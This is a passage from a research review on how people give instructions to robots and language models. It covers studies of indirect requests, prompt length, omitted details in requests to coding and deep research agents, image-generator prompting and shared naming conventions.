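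Participants also seem to have made their movements easier for the computer to detect. Their hands travelled further and stopped more abruptly, although the overall difference in movement was not quite significant (p = .06). Herberg and colleagues had also expected slower movements, but participants moved faster for the computer. The researchers suggest that participants may have been imitating how they thought a machine would move.

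The participants demonstrated each task to all three learners in a row, which may have encouraged them to treat the learners differently. A pilot study had found differences on only two of ten measures. Still, the results illustrate how people can give a machine more detail about movements and less about goals, a combination that a word count or total duration would miss.

### Requests that are not literal

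People often make indirect requests of robots, such as "Could you reach the cup?" A robot that took this literally would answer "yes" and leave the cup where it was, so people who believed that robots took everything literally would be expected to avoid such requests.

*Thank You for Sharing that Interesting Fact!* (Williams, Thames and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which 49 people either ordered food from a robot waiter or told a robot to knock down towers of cans. A hidden operator controlled the robot, which acted on indirect requests for half of the participants and took them literally for the rest. When someone in the second group said "I need a salad", the robot thanked them for sharing an interesting fact and asked them to give an order.

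Overall, 52% of task-related utterances were indirect. People phrased an average of 75% of their requests indirectly in the restaurant, but only 16% when directing the demolition. Much of this indirectness seems to be habit, since "Could I get a Coke?" is a standard way to order a drink. Someone who says this to a robot waiter may not have considered whether it will understand.

People also kept using indirect requests after the robot had failed to understand them. The median participant's share of indirect requests was 40% with the literal robot and 100% with the robot that understood them, so the literal robot seems to have made people more direct. Each participant had three orders to give, and the literal robot acted only on direct ones. Someone who completed all three with a 40% share therefore made two indirect requests that failed.

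Bennett and colleagues offer some evidence that people adjust before a robot fails. Of 17 people who thought the robot was autonomous, 12 used at least one indirect request with a human listener, but only five did with the robot. The group who thought a person controlled the robot showed no such drop. The difference between the groups was not quite significant (p = .053), and the overall proportion of indirect requests didn't differ between robot and human listeners.

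The interviews in Zhang, Ratnayake and colleagues (2025), in *Can you pass that tool?*, help to explain why people keep making indirect requests. Thirty-six people worked with a humanoid robot on three jobs: building with foam bricks, sorting cubes and polishing a block. Two experimenters secretly controlled the robot. One moved its arm from behind a one-way mirror, and the other chose its replies while sitting beside it in full view, supposedly as a safety precaution. They made the robot either understand indirect requests or respond only to direct commands. Participants most often said that they used indirect requests to be polite. Some in the group with the literal robot said that they slipped back into them without thinking, even after they had realised that the robot didn't understand. (One participant thought that politeness to a robot was wasted effort and preferred direct commands.)

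Some participants who thought the robot understood a lot also said this made them more likely to speak indirectly. One man who had used language models extensively doubted that the robot would grasp an implied request, so he mostly gave direct commands, even though his robot could have understood indirect ones. These are the participants' own explanations, however, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how often each group used indirect requests.

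When the literal robot failed to act, participants often thought it had misheard them, so they repeated the same indirect request slowly, word by word. This would have been sensible if the robot had trouble hearing, but it didn't help because the robot had already heard every word. Like the users Fischer describes, participants correctly noticed a failure but attributed it to the wrong ability.

An indirect request can be as detailed as a direct one. "Can you move the red cube to the left corner?" identifies the same cube and destination as "Move the red cube to the left corner," so a robot that recognises the common "Can you" form gets the same information from either. Other indirect requests leave out details. One of Zhang and colleagues' participants said "And the last one please" to make the robot turn the block to its final side, relying on an earlier request. People tended to use such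 context-dependent requests when they were confident that the robot shared their understanding of the task.

Requests that rely on common ground are better evidence of audience design than polite requests, which mostly show that people talk to robots in familiar ways. Polite requests also weaken the popular claim that people imagine a literal listener, since many people don't change even this most obviously non-literal part of their speech.

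### Robots that run on language models

When a robot runs on a working language model, researchers can judge an instruction against what the robot can actually do. In *Exploring a GPT-based Large Language Model for Variable Autonomy*, Lakhnati, Pascher and Gerken (2023) asked 12 people to direct three simulated robots by voice in virtual reality. Each robot used OpenAI's GPT-4 to interpret speech and choose actions. Participants saw a picture of the required result, such as plates in a bin or a robot behind a door, and had to work out the instructions themselves.

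Two participants compared instructing the robots to talking to young children, because they felt they had to keep instructions simple or very specific. Another compared it to talking to a dog. Several broke the jobs into small steps, addressed one robot at a time and waited for it to finish before continuing. One participant instead gave all three robots their orders in a single turn, telling one robot to pick up a weight after another robot had put it down, and was surprised by how elaborate the instructions could be.

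These habits seem to have come largely from people's initial expectations. Lakhnati and colleagues found that participants generally chose a level of complexity at the start and kept to it, even after the robots made mistakes. Some repeated a robot's name and the whole command when a one-phrase answer to its question would have been enough. One participant explained that they hadn't believed the robot would understand a reply.

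Lukin, Pollard and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences and Factors of Stylistic Differences in Human-Robot Dialogue*, also found that people's styles differ when nobody tells them how to speak to a robot. Some used more words than others, and some put several requests into one instruction while others gave them one at a time. Different styles led to different rates of miscommunication, and style was correlated with trust and with experience with the robot. The correlation with trust doesn't show whether trust changes how people give instructions or whether a style that works well makes people trust the robot more.

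Lakhnati and colleagues' participants sometimes gave more detail than GPT-4 needed and sometimes too little. They often didn't need to split a job into the smallest possible steps, since the system could sometimes do this itself. When one participant asked a robot to throw three plates in the bin, it moved to each plate, picked it up and threw it away without further help. But when others asked a robot to pick up an object across the room, it sometimes replied that the object was out of reach and asked whether it should move closer first. One participant pointed out that a person would simply have walked over to the object, in this case a key.

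The robots' vocabulary was also unpredictable. They understood many different verbs for moving, but one rejected a command to go to "the blue trash can" because it had only the term "trash bin" for that object, although it then offered to go there. Participants strongly agreed (5.9 out of 7 on average) that they sometimes wondered whether they were using the right word. Because the robots were so inconsistent, extra detail was a reasonable precaution, even though much of it turned out to be unnecessary.

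The comparison with children doesn't show that people treat these robots differently from human listeners, because the study had no human listener. The other robot studies described here also don't compare a person with a robot that runs on a current language model. GPT-4 is far behind today's models, which should need less help with obvious steps such as walking over to a key. But a better language model won't enable a robot to know which of two keys the user can see. In the study, one participant asked for "the key" because they had noticed only one, and the robot asked which key they meant.

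## Writing tasks for language models

There is good evidence that many people leave important details out of their requests to language models, but little evidence for the popular explanation that they trust the models too much. In the study that most directly compares an AI with a human listener, people wrote about twice as much for the AI.

### One project described twice

Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, asked 16 software engineers, researchers and designers to imagine they were managers with a project for a new team member. Participants chose their own projects, such as a gesture-controlled musical instrument or a plan for a home renovation, but each had to be fairly complex and take a few months. They had 20 minutes to describe the project to a human colleague and 20 minutes to describe it to an AI, in an order that varied between participants. The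 researchers told them that the AI was competent, ran on the latest models (at the time Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5) and could search the internet, run code and write documents.

The descriptions averaged 346 words for the AI and 175 for the colleague. Lengths varied a lot (standard deviations of 220 and 132 words), but the same people wrote both versions, so the difference can't come from one group being wordier.

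Both versions usually covered the purpose of the project, its goals, its milestones and some open questions. The AI versions then added three kinds of material:

- **Prescribed outputs.** All 16 participants told the AI what to produce in more detail. An engineer who wanted a script-writing assistant wrote out a sample dialogue and asked for character summaries, a five-act story structure and a sketch of the interface.
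- **Sources.** Eight participants said where the AI should look for information. The one planning a renovation listed the city's building and planning departments, records of the neighbourhood and social media posts.
- **Check-ins.** About half told the AI when to stop and report. One wanted a daily update on what it had learned and where it was stuck. Another told it to wait for approval of her search criteria before it started a literature review.

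The check-ins contain little information about the task itself. Under the mention-or-omit rule described earlier, prescribed outputs and sources replace the listener's guesses, while check-ins make a wrong guess less harmful by catching it sooner. So although the word count doubled, participants did not tell the AI twice as much about the work.

In the colleague's version, participants often also tried to make the project sound exciting and asked questions, such as whether the colleague would be interested in part of it. That version was still half as long, so the gap in task detail may be wider than the total word counts suggest.

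### The reasons participants gave

In interviews afterwards, participants said they expected the AI to take instructions literally and miss their intent. One engineer worried that an AI told to "use a database" would pick a sophisticated one that was very hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would understand that the project needed something simple. Participants also expected the AI to "steamroll right ahead" when it was unsure. Although they thought it knew a great deal, they didn't trust it to apply the right knowledge. A researcher planning a review of work on disability chose the background reading herself because she doubted the AI's grounding in the subject.

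These beliefs are close to the first popular claim, which describes the machine as a literal listener. Participants described the AI as both powerful and literal, which also supports the earlier suggestion that people distinguish being literal from being incompetent.

Some of what they left out for the colleague depended on common ground. The man planning the renovation said that for a human he would keep the first two paragraphs and delete the rest, including the list of sources. He said that if someone didn't know to go to the planning department, he shouldn't have hired them.

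Participants also gave AIs longer documents for a reason unrelated to doubts about competence. They thought a long document would overwhelm a colleague and might be rude, so they shortened their rambling notes for people. They saw no need to do this for an AI, which could read everything without being "overwhelmed or insulted". One said that she wouldn't give a person all 5,000 files at once.

An instruction to an AI can be longer than one to a colleague simply because the AI's reading time doesn't matter. Suppose a detail takes a shop manager one minute to write and a colleague half a minute to read, and getting it wrong wastes 20 minutes. If the manager counts the colleague's time, the detail is worth including only if the colleague has less than a 92.5% chance of getting it right without being told. For an AI, the threshold is 95%. A manager who thinks each has a 94% chance should therefore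 include the detail for the AI but not for the colleague, despite thinking them equally able.

Petridis and colleagues point out that their participants worked for a large technology company, where users rarely see the bill for computing. People who pay for each request may not think of an AI's attention as free. The interviews also can't show how many of the extra 171 words came from the belief that an AI's attention is free and how many came from doubts about its judgement.

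All 16 participants came from the researchers' institution and had long experience with AI tools that work for extended periods. Writing detailed specifications was already part of their jobs. Less technical users with the same doubts might do the work themselves instead of writing a longer document. Writing both versions within an hour may also have encouraged participants to make them different.

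Nobody carried out the projects, so the study can't show whether 346 words were too many or too few for the AI. Participants' doubts came from experience with the models of 2025, and those doubts may be less justified for newer models.

### How much people write in practice

Few requests to language models describe months of work. *PromptPrint* (2026) analyses 20,680 prompts from 1,034 users of WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people agreed to share in return for free access to OpenAI's models. The median prompt was 98 characters long, under 20 words of ordinary English, and the mean was 187.

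Typical prompt length depends heavily on what people want. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) found a median of 114 words among WildChat requests for stories, although it excluded prompts under 20 words. *Search Arena* (2025) reports that WildChat prompts were on average about ten times as long as prompts to models with web search, and attributes the difference to the two groups' different goals.

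Averages from chat logs can also mislead because people paste in text they didn't write for that conversation. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that 39% of the 4.8 million conversations in a later version of WildChat began with a template, meaning the same 500 characters as at least 100 others. One template, which asks for image descriptions to feed to another AI system, accounted for more than 145,000 conversations. Its length is almost no evidence of how able each user thought the model was.

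A short instruction can be adequate. In *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding*, Hu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) studied "vibe coding", in which people describe what they want in ordinary language and an AI writes the code. Participants saw a picture of an animal and told GPT-5 how to recreate it. Over 15 rounds, they compared the latest attempt with the previous one, kept the better one and gave a new instruction. In another condition, GPT-5 also compared the attempts and gave the instructions.

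People's instructions averaged about 18 words and GPT-5's averaged 755. After the first round, independent raters found the pictures guided by people and those guided by GPT-5 about equally close to the originals. By the last round, people's pictures were clearly better, because theirs had improved while GPT-5's had got worse. Limiting GPT-5 to 10, 20 or 30 words didn't help it, so people's advantage didn't come from brevity itself. Hu and colleagues think people were better at identifying what was wrong with the current picture, while GPT-5 kept describing the target.

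Instructions averaging 18 words were enough for steady progress in a task where each instruction only had to improve on the last result. The experiment had no human listener in GPT-5's place, so it can't show whether people would have given a human illustrator more detail.

A long request can still leave out important information. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) examined 718 opening requests from developers to coding agents, which are AI systems that read, change and run code on their own. The requests averaged 1,427 characters, more than seven times the mean in *PromptPrint*. Yet 88% either stated only the problem or added limited information such as a link or a date. Only 5% explained what the correct behaviour would be or why the user wanted a new feature.

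### Messages to people and to assistants

Kim and colleagues compared these requests with 1,229 tasks from two standard tests of coding agents. The tasks come from problems that developers reported, mostly to other people, on the code-sharing site GitHub. The researchers found that 88% of the requests to agents contained little information, compared with only 7% of the tasks.

The two situations differ in more than the listener, which weakens this evidence that people say too little to AI. The test creators selected their issues, and GitHub's standard forms prompt people for details such as the steps that reproduce a fault. A stranger reading an issue also can't see the writer's computer, whereas a coding agent usually works inside the user's own project, so a developer could reasonably leave out anything the agent can look up. Developers would probably also tell a colleague at the same desk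 less than they would put in a public report.

Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared real customer messages sent to human agents with those sent to chatbots built on language models. A language model scored each message from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Messages to humans scored 14.5% higher for politeness and 5.3% higher for grammar. Messages to chatbots scored 0.5% higher for both informativeness and clarity, but neither difference was statistically significant.

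Customers therefore seem to have been blunter with chatbots but to have given them no less information. The comparison wasn't an experiment, so customers who reached a chatbot may have had different problems from those who reached a person. A model assigned the scores, and the data are private, so other researchers can't check whether a "4" for informativeness meant the same thing in both settings. Zhang and Yu suggest that customers saw chatbots as less socially sensitive or less able to interpret nuance, but they didn't measure those beliefs.

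They also describe an earlier study of chat services that combined software with human staff. People wrote longer messages when they knew that a human was involved, mainly because they wanted to make a good impression. A message to a machine can be shorter without leaving out any facts the machine needs, as with the compliments and small talk in Shechtman and Horowitz's experiment.

### Is trust in the model the reason?

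Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) give the popular explanation in *Position: Alignment has a Fantasia Problem*, writing that users often assume a fluent model can infer missing goals and so give it poorly specified problems. The title refers to the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to carry water and falls asleep while it floods the room.

The three studies the paper cites for this assumption are about other subjects. One is about the mental effects of writing essays with ChatGPT, and the other two are about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Someone can trust an answer too much after reading it without having trusted the model to guess what they left out of the question. The paper argues for changing how developers train AI systems and reports no new measurements of what users believe.

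Jo and colleagues also propose causes other than overestimation. Users may underestimate models too, and fall back on generic commands because they don't know what help is available. People prefer quick action to planning, and much of what they want is hard to put into words. A single text box encourages one-line requests, and a subscription makes each further request feel free.

One of their invented examples shows how hard it is to tell such causes apart. A user writes, "Give me advice. I keep procrastinating on my math homework." The user is a doctoral student with clinical depression and a full schedule who has to graduate this semester, but the request mentions none of this. The student might expect the model to infer these details, might not know what kind of help they want, or might be too tired to type more. They might plan to add the details if the advice doesn't fit, or might not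 realise that the depression matters.

Each explanation predicts that something different would lead the student to write more:

| Possible cause of a short request | What should lengthen it |
|---|---|
| Confidence that the model will fill the gaps | Learning that the model is less able than the user thought |
| Unclear goals | Time to think, or a draft to react to |
| Saving effort | A reward for a better result, or an easier way to add detail |
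| Expecting to correct the result later | Being allowed only one attempt |
| Not noticing what is missing | A question that points to the gap |

The most direct test of the popular explanation would be to tell some users that a model is basic and others that the same model is advanced, as Pearson and colleagues did with their start-up screens, and then count the necessary facts each group leaves out. None of the studies in this section did that. The closest evidence is the image-prompt experiment mentioned earlier, in which people wrote longer prompts for a stronger model.

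### What users had in mind but didn't write

The best evidence on unclear goals comes from *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which 1,058 people used a chatbot for everyday tasks of their own choosing. Participants could record why they had sent each message and how they reacted to each reply. The chatbot ran on one of 20 models and couldn't see these notes.

In one conversation, a user asked a chatbot for help preparing for a trip. According to the private note, the user was an anxious and inexperienced international traveller. The chatbot gave a standard checklist, which the user found generic and unhelpful for a conference trip. The user then asked for a more structured breakdown but still didn't explain what had been wrong with the first reply.

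A language model rated how fully each message covered the reason behind it, from 1 (no overlap) to 5 (full coverage), and the average was 3.22. When three leading models tried to infer the reasons from the conversation, their guesses scored only 2.93 for similarity to what users had written.

People in this study could often state information they had left out of their messages, so unclear goals can't fully explain the omissions. They may have been confident in the model, wanted to save effort, expected to correct things later, or not seen that the information was relevant. Some of it may also have been unnecessary, since a chatbot can give a good recipe without knowing why someone is cooking. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that writing down a reason may have made it clearer to people than it was when they sent the message.

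People retried or revised an earlier request in only 2.9% of messages, but this is weak evidence that their first attempts contained enough detail. The private notes revealed 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction, compared with 450 visible in the messages, so people who don't complain may have settled for a poor answer.

Other studies give participants a fixed goal. Participants in the vibe-coding experiment could see the target picture throughout, so they can't have written short instructions because they didn't know what they wanted. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes a user study in which people write a prompt to recreate a picture, then answer up to 15 questions from an assistant, stopping whenever they like. The system generates only one image, at the end, and people earn a bonus if it closely matches the original.

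That design gives people a clear goal and no chance to correct the result. Each question also points out a gap in their instructions, so someone who stops answering early probably either doesn't want to spend more effort or thinks the assistant already has enough. Asking them would distinguish between these two reasons.

### Correcting the result later

People who use coding agents often correct the results. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions for *SWE-chat* from developers who had agreed to public logging, the same source that Kim and colleagues used. Users objected to the agent's work in 45.7% of turns, often with a correction or a report that something had failed, and interrupted it in another 4.5%. The agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification.

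Baumann and colleagues also sorted sessions by how users behaved. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who kept a stable goal and corrected the agent in detail. The "vague requester", who left decisions to the agent, was less common. Many of the expert nitpickers evidently knew what they wanted but told the agent a little at a time.

These figures come from automated labels and from early adopters who work on open-source software. They also describe what users did after seeing the agent's work. A developer who corrects an agent five times may have planned to work that way, or may have thought the first message was complete. To distinguish these two cases, researchers could ask developers before the agent starts whether they expect to send corrections, or give half of them only one attempt.

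People may write so little in chat, and so much in the study by Petridis and colleagues, because in chat they expect to correct the result. Under the mention-or-omit rule, a user can sensibly leave out a detail when a mistake takes a minute to fix and include it when the mistake would waste a day, even if their opinion of the model is the same in both cases.

The participants who wrote long specifications also had problems that confidence doesn't explain. Some said that people often don't know clearly what they want at the start of a project, and that they would like an AI to help them work it out. A long specification may therefore prescribe a report's format in detail and still leave its purpose vague.

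*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses logs to show what people add to a question after seeing a poor result. Three junior researchers spent two weeks putting their own questions to a deep research agent, an AI system that searches for documents, reads them and writes a long report with citations. When a report wasn't what they wanted, they rewrote the question and tried again. Of 203 pairs of first and final questions, 176 had new information in the final version.

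In 45% of those 176 pairs, the first question lacked a limit on its scope, such as a period, place or population. In 37% it lacked a precise technical term, and in 33% it lacked a preference about the answer, such as what to compare. Some questions lacked more than one of these. The percentages cover only questions that had failed, so they don't show how often people's questions are incomplete in general.

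The researchers had also read at least one report between the first question and the last. The pairs don't show whether they knew the missing term all along and didn't think to include it, or learned it from the report and so couldn't have asked the question properly at first.

Overall, these studies give less support to overconfidence in the model as a reason for leaving out details than to saving effort, correcting results later or overlooking gaps. This is partly because researchers have studied the other reasons more closely. Users may well be overconfident when they give an unfamiliar task to an impressive new system, and these studies don't rule that out.

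### Which omissions matter

Developers' requests to coding agents omit some information that agents can find themselves and some that they can't. Kim and colleagues rewrote 381 coding tasks to resemble real requests and gave them to seven models. The models' average success rate was 6.4 percentage points lower than with the original descriptions. Stating the desired behaviour raised the success rate for bug fixes by eight points, and stating the motivation raised it for new features by up to seven.

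Steps to reproduce a fault and details of the computing environment made no measurable difference. An agent can often discover these by running the code, but it can't learn why a user wants a feature that way. Judged by what helps the agent, the developers were right to leave out the steps and environment details, but they should have included the user's reasons.

*AM-Bench* (2026) separates omissions by their effects. Its researchers gave agents tasks in which a goal, some context or a constraint was either ambiguous or missing:

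- Without a clear goal, agents completed far fewer tasks. The rate fell by 57.2 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask for information.
- Without clear context, agents used about 66,600 more tokens (the small units of text that models process) and were no more successful. They may have spent the extra work finding and comparing possible sources of data.
- Without a clear constraint, agents still completed almost as many tasks, but the share that respected the constraint fell by 73 percentage points.

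Leaving out a constraint is especially risky for users who plan to correct mistakes later, because the finished work may look fine. If the shop manager forgets to say that a supplier's prices are confidential, an agent could produce a well-made catalogue that includes them.

### When a research agent gets half a question

Wen and colleagues tested how much missing details affect research reports. They took questions from three existing tests of deep research agents and made up to four incomplete versions of each. One lacked the limits on scope, one had general words in place of technical terms, one lacked preferences about the answer, and one combined all three changes. A language model then judged each report against the original, complete question.

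The agents' scores dropped most when questions lost their limits on scope or their technical terms. On ResearchQA, one of the three tests, where scores run from 0 to 1, the averages were 0.14 to 0.18 lower without limits on scope and 0.16 to 0.23 lower with general words in place of technical terms. These comparisons are rough, because only questions that contained a detail could lose it. Removing a stated preference had less effect, lowering the average by less than 0.02 on DeepResearch Bench, where 58 questions stated one.

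One question was about the benefits and risks of the inhaled drug tranexamic acid for bleeding after a tonsil operation. When the question didn't mention the operation, the agent wrote mostly about bleeding from the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. In another case, replacing the name of a fungus with "a fungus" lowered the score from 0.75 to 0.25.

Omitting details did not always lower the score. One question asked how sodium hydroxide improves a mineral called zeolite for cleaning biogas. When "a base" and "a mineral adsorbent" replaced the two names, the agent still discussed both substances, and its score rose from 0.59 to 0.84. The reworded question fits few mineral adsorbents, compared with the thousands of species that fit "a fungus".

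The table shows the average score for complete questions, then for questions that lacked all three kinds of detail, with the percentage loss.

| Agent | ResearchQA | ScholarQA-Bench | DeepResearch Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.79 to 0.29 (62.8%) | 0.48 to 0.31 (35.5%) | 0.46 to 0.26 (43.6%) |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 0.61 to 0.22 (64.8%) | 0.52 to 0.38 (25.8%) | 0.39 to 0.21 (45.4%) |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.84 to 0.33 (60.2%) | 0.44 to 0.21 (52.8%) | 0.43 to 0.26 (40.0%) |

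Wen and colleagues conclude that agents with higher scores on complete questions generally lost more in absolute terms. They suggest that agents trained specifically for research depend more on users to specify what they need. On ResearchQA, the best of the three agents lost the most, 0.51, and the weakest lost the least, 0.40. But all three lost between 60% and 65% of their score, so most of the difference arises because the same percentage cut takes more points from a higher score.

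The pattern also doesn't hold on ScholarQA-Bench, where GPT-5.4 had the highest score with complete questions and its score fell the least. So the results don't show that more capable agents are more fragile in general. "Stronger" here also means better at these tests, since DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch are fairly small models with special training.

Greater ability did little to make up for missing details. On ResearchQA, the gap between the best and worst agents shrank from 0.23 to 0.12 when the questions lacked details. Even an excellent researcher may write about the wrong fungus if the user doesn't specify which one. Omitting details can therefore be a mistake even when the user is right that the model is highly capable.

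Readers would have seen little sign of this in the reports. Wen and colleagues measured citation precision (the share of cited documents that supported the claims attached to them) in two agents and found no significant change. A reader who checked the references would have found them about as reliable as before, even though the report answered a different question.

The agents rarely warned users either. When a question lacked all three kinds of detail, they gave no sign that anything was missing in 48% to 93% of cases, depending on the agent and the test. GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13% to 18% of cases, and the other two agents did so in 2% or less. When only one kind of detail was missing, GPT-5.4 asked in less than 10% of cases on every test.

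More often, an agent that noticed the gap stated an assumption and carried on. In three of the four kinds of incomplete question, these answers lost more of their score than answers from agents that hadn't noticed the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents mainly noticed the gaps that were hardest to fill, so stating the assumption may not have caused the loss. A stated assumption at least shows the user which detail to supply next time. A user who gets a polished report without one has to notice alone that it doesn't match what they wanted, which is hardest for the people who most need the research.

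## How people change the detail after seeing what the machine does

Users start with a guess about what a machine can do, then revise it by comparing the result with what they wanted. They can add missing detail to the next instruction if the result is wrong, or drop a detail if the result is right without it. Experience should therefore correct some wrong beliefs about machines, but it can't when the result looks the same whether the belief is right or wrong.

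### Learning by leaving something out

In the earlier example, the user is 90% sure that a new assistant will stand the wine glasses upright unprompted, but mentions it anyway in case the assistant is a literal listener. The assistant then packs the glasses upright, as either kind of listener would after being told, so the user learns nothing about which kind it is and has the same reason to mention the detail next time.

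Leaving the detail out once would settle the question. With the earlier figures (one minute to mention it, 20 to redo a badly packed box), that would waste two minutes on average, one more than mentioning it would take. But there is a 90% chance that the user could then save a minute on every later box, so on average the trial is worthwhile if at least two more boxes will follow.

A user who trusts the assistant too much doesn't need to plan a trial to discover this, because they already leave out the detail and see the mistake in the first badly packed box. So when errors are easy to see, people should lose excessive trust in a machine faster than excessive doubt, and should keep giving more detail than the machine needs for longer than they keep giving too little.

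### Longer prompts for a better image generator

The clearest evidence that people change their instructions after seeing results comes from the experiment for which Jahani and colleagues devised their effort formula. In December 2023, they recruited 2,059 people online, 1,893 of whom met the conditions for the analysis. Each person saw one of 15 pictures, such as a woman in a surgical mask holding a basket of groceries, and had up to 25 minutes to try to reproduce it with an image generator, using at least ten prompts. The picture stayed on screen beside their earlier prompts and results. Participants earned $4, plus $8 if their best image ranked in the top fifth.

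The researchers randomly gave each person one of three versions of OpenAI's image generator:

- DALL-E 2, an older model
- DALL-E 3, a more capable model, with an instruction to use the prompt as written
- DALL-E 3 with its usual hidden step, in which GPT-4 rewrites the prompt first

The participants didn't know there were different versions of the generator, so its reputation couldn't affect what they wrote. All three groups had the same information until the first image appeared, so any systematic difference in their later prompts must have come from the images they saw.

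People using DALL-E 3 without its usual prompt rewriting wrote prompts that were on average 24% longer than the DALL-E 2 group's, and the gap widened over the ten attempts. Nouns and adjectives made up about the same share of words in both groups, so the extra words were probably description rather than padding. The DALL-E 3 group also kept more of their previous prompt each time.

Jahani and colleagues then ran the prompts from these two groups through both generators. Software scored how closely each image matched the original picture. The table shows the average scores relative to the average for DALL-E 2 users' prompts run on DALL-E 2.

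| Prompts written by users of | Run on | Difference in similarity |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 2 | 0 (baseline) |
| DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 3 | +0.0164 |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 2 | +0.0020 (not significant) |

The better generator, DALL-E 3, accounted for 51% of the gain over DALL-E 2, and changes in the prompts accounted for the other 49%. The total gain was modest, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the share due to prompts is less certain (p = .024). The prompts written for DALL-E 3 gave no reliable benefit on DALL-E 2, so the DALL-E 2 group apparently lost little by writing less.

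In this experiment, people gave the more capable machine more detail, which is the opposite of what the second popular claim predicts. But the more capable machine was the one that made better use of detail. No generator could guess the contents of a picture that only the user could see, so users had little chance to learn that a detail was unnecessary. In a task where the machine can fill gaps, the same process could make instructions shorter. The experiment also didn't measure what people thought of their generator while they worked. They may have kept adding whatever seemed to improve the image, without forming any view of the generator's ability.

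The researchers had told everyone in written instructions that the generator kept no memory of earlier prompts, but many people's second prompts still referred to their first, as if the generator could remember it. Average similarity dipped on the second attempt in both groups. By the third, such references were rare and similarity had recovered. People seem to have learned that the generator had no memory only after seeing a disappointing image.

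The amount of change that worked best seemed to depend on how good the last image was. After a good image, people who stayed close to their previous prompt did better on the next attempt. After a poor one, a moderate change tended to work better than a slight change or a completely new prompt. These are correlations, so differences in users' skill may partly explain them.

### When the system changes the words

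People whose prompts went through the usual GPT-4 rewriting still did better than the DALL-E 2 group, but by only 0.0069, compared with 0.0164 without rewriting. Rewriting therefore removed 58% of the gain from the better generator (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%). Jahani and colleagues found that GPT-4 often added irrelevant details or subtly changed the user's meaning. Its rewrites may have favored attractive images when the user wanted an accurate copy.

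Rewriting might do more harm than this comparison suggests, because the researchers couldn't fully turn it off for the other DALL-E 3 group. GPT-4 still altered 59% of that group's prompts, though usually less heavily.

Hidden rewriting can spoil the current image and mislead the user about which words worked. Suppose someone asks for "a basket" and GPT-4 adds ripe fruit to the prompt. The user sees unwanted fruit and may conclude that the generator associates baskets with fruit, or that they need to describe the basket more fully. Jahani and colleagues didn't run this group's prompts through the other generator, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from spoiled images and how much from worse learning.

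### Descriptions that shrink with practice

In all three of Dunn and Cai's shape experiments, people used fewer redundant descriptions as the game went on. The drop was faster with concise partners than with wordy ones. According to the statistical model for the first experiment, the odds of a redundant description fell by about 40% with a concise partner and 20% with a wordy one each time the trial number doubled.

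Redundancy may have declined because people became more confident in their partner, which followed a script and never showed any difficulty in understanding. Dunn and Cai consider that explanation, but they also suggest that people may have stopped bothering to type unnecessary words. They didn't test which was right. Copying the partner can't fully explain the decline, because redundancy fell even when the partner used a redundant word every time.

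Comparing how redundancy changed under the two labels would help distinguish these explanations. If people had started with a low opinion of the computer and then revised it, redundancy should have fallen faster with the "computer" than with the "human". Dunn and Cai's published analysis of change over time doesn't include this comparison, but the data are public.

People can also shorten their descriptions for a partner that is doing badly. In the basket experiment by Zeng and colleagues, people describing the 12 baskets to GPT-5.2 used about 32 fewer content words with each successive round, and people describing them to another person used about 37 fewer. Accuracy rose with a human partner but not with the model, which participants later rated poorly, so growing confidence in the model probably doesn't explain why people shortened their descriptions to it.

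When the roles were reversed and people chose baskets from the model's descriptions, some first asked it to clarify. They then seemed to realise that it communicated badly and gave up. A user who says less over time may therefore have lost confidence in the machine instead of gaining it.

Experience can also change what an instruction contains without changing its length. *De la représentation de l'interlocuteur vers un modèle utilisateur formel* (2004), a French paper on systems that search for information using requests in ordinary language, reports that users more familiar with the system put more relevant information into their first requests but used the same number of words. For example, a newcomer might write "I would like to know about trains to Paris please", while a regular user might write "Trains from Lyon to Paris this Friday, arriving before noon". Both requests have ten words,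 but the second gives the system three more facts to search with.

This improvement doesn't require any change in how able users think the system is, since they may simply have learned which facts it needs.

### Short names that people and models don't share

When two people refer to the same thing repeatedly, they can use fewer words by settling on a name for it, as Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's pair did. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a person and a language model could do this together.

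In the first experiment, partners took turns describing one of ten abstract figures for the other to find. They played 50 turns, in five blocks that each covered every figure once, and learned after each turn whether the choice was right. The 109 students who completed the game played with either another student or GPT-5, and the researchers didn't tell them which. The researchers also had copies of GPT-5 play with each other.

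| Partners | Correct choices | Words per description |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% rising to 93% | 20 falling to 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% rising to 99% | 58 falling to 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% rising to about 70% | About 30 by the last block |

People wrote longer descriptions for GPT-5 than for each other. Most of those paired with GPT-5 had probably guessed that their partner was an AI, since 83% said so afterwards. But these pairs also made many more mistakes, which would be a reason to write more even for a partner believed to be human.

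Pairs of people used a pure analogy for a figure, such as "the ice skater", in 68% of their descriptions. Pairs of GPT-5 copies did so in only 5%, and more often described shapes. In mixed pairs, people often proposed a short name that GPT-5 didn't adopt. When GPT-5 described a figure to a person, it wasn't reliably more likely to keep wording that had worked than wording that had failed.

In the second experiment, Jones and colleagues wrote a "humanlike" prompt that told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them during the game. With this prompt, people and GPT-5 exchanged messages about as short as those between two people. These pairs were slightly more accurate than pairs using the ordinary prompt (p = .04), but still much less accurate than two people, and they reused less of the wording from earlier rounds.

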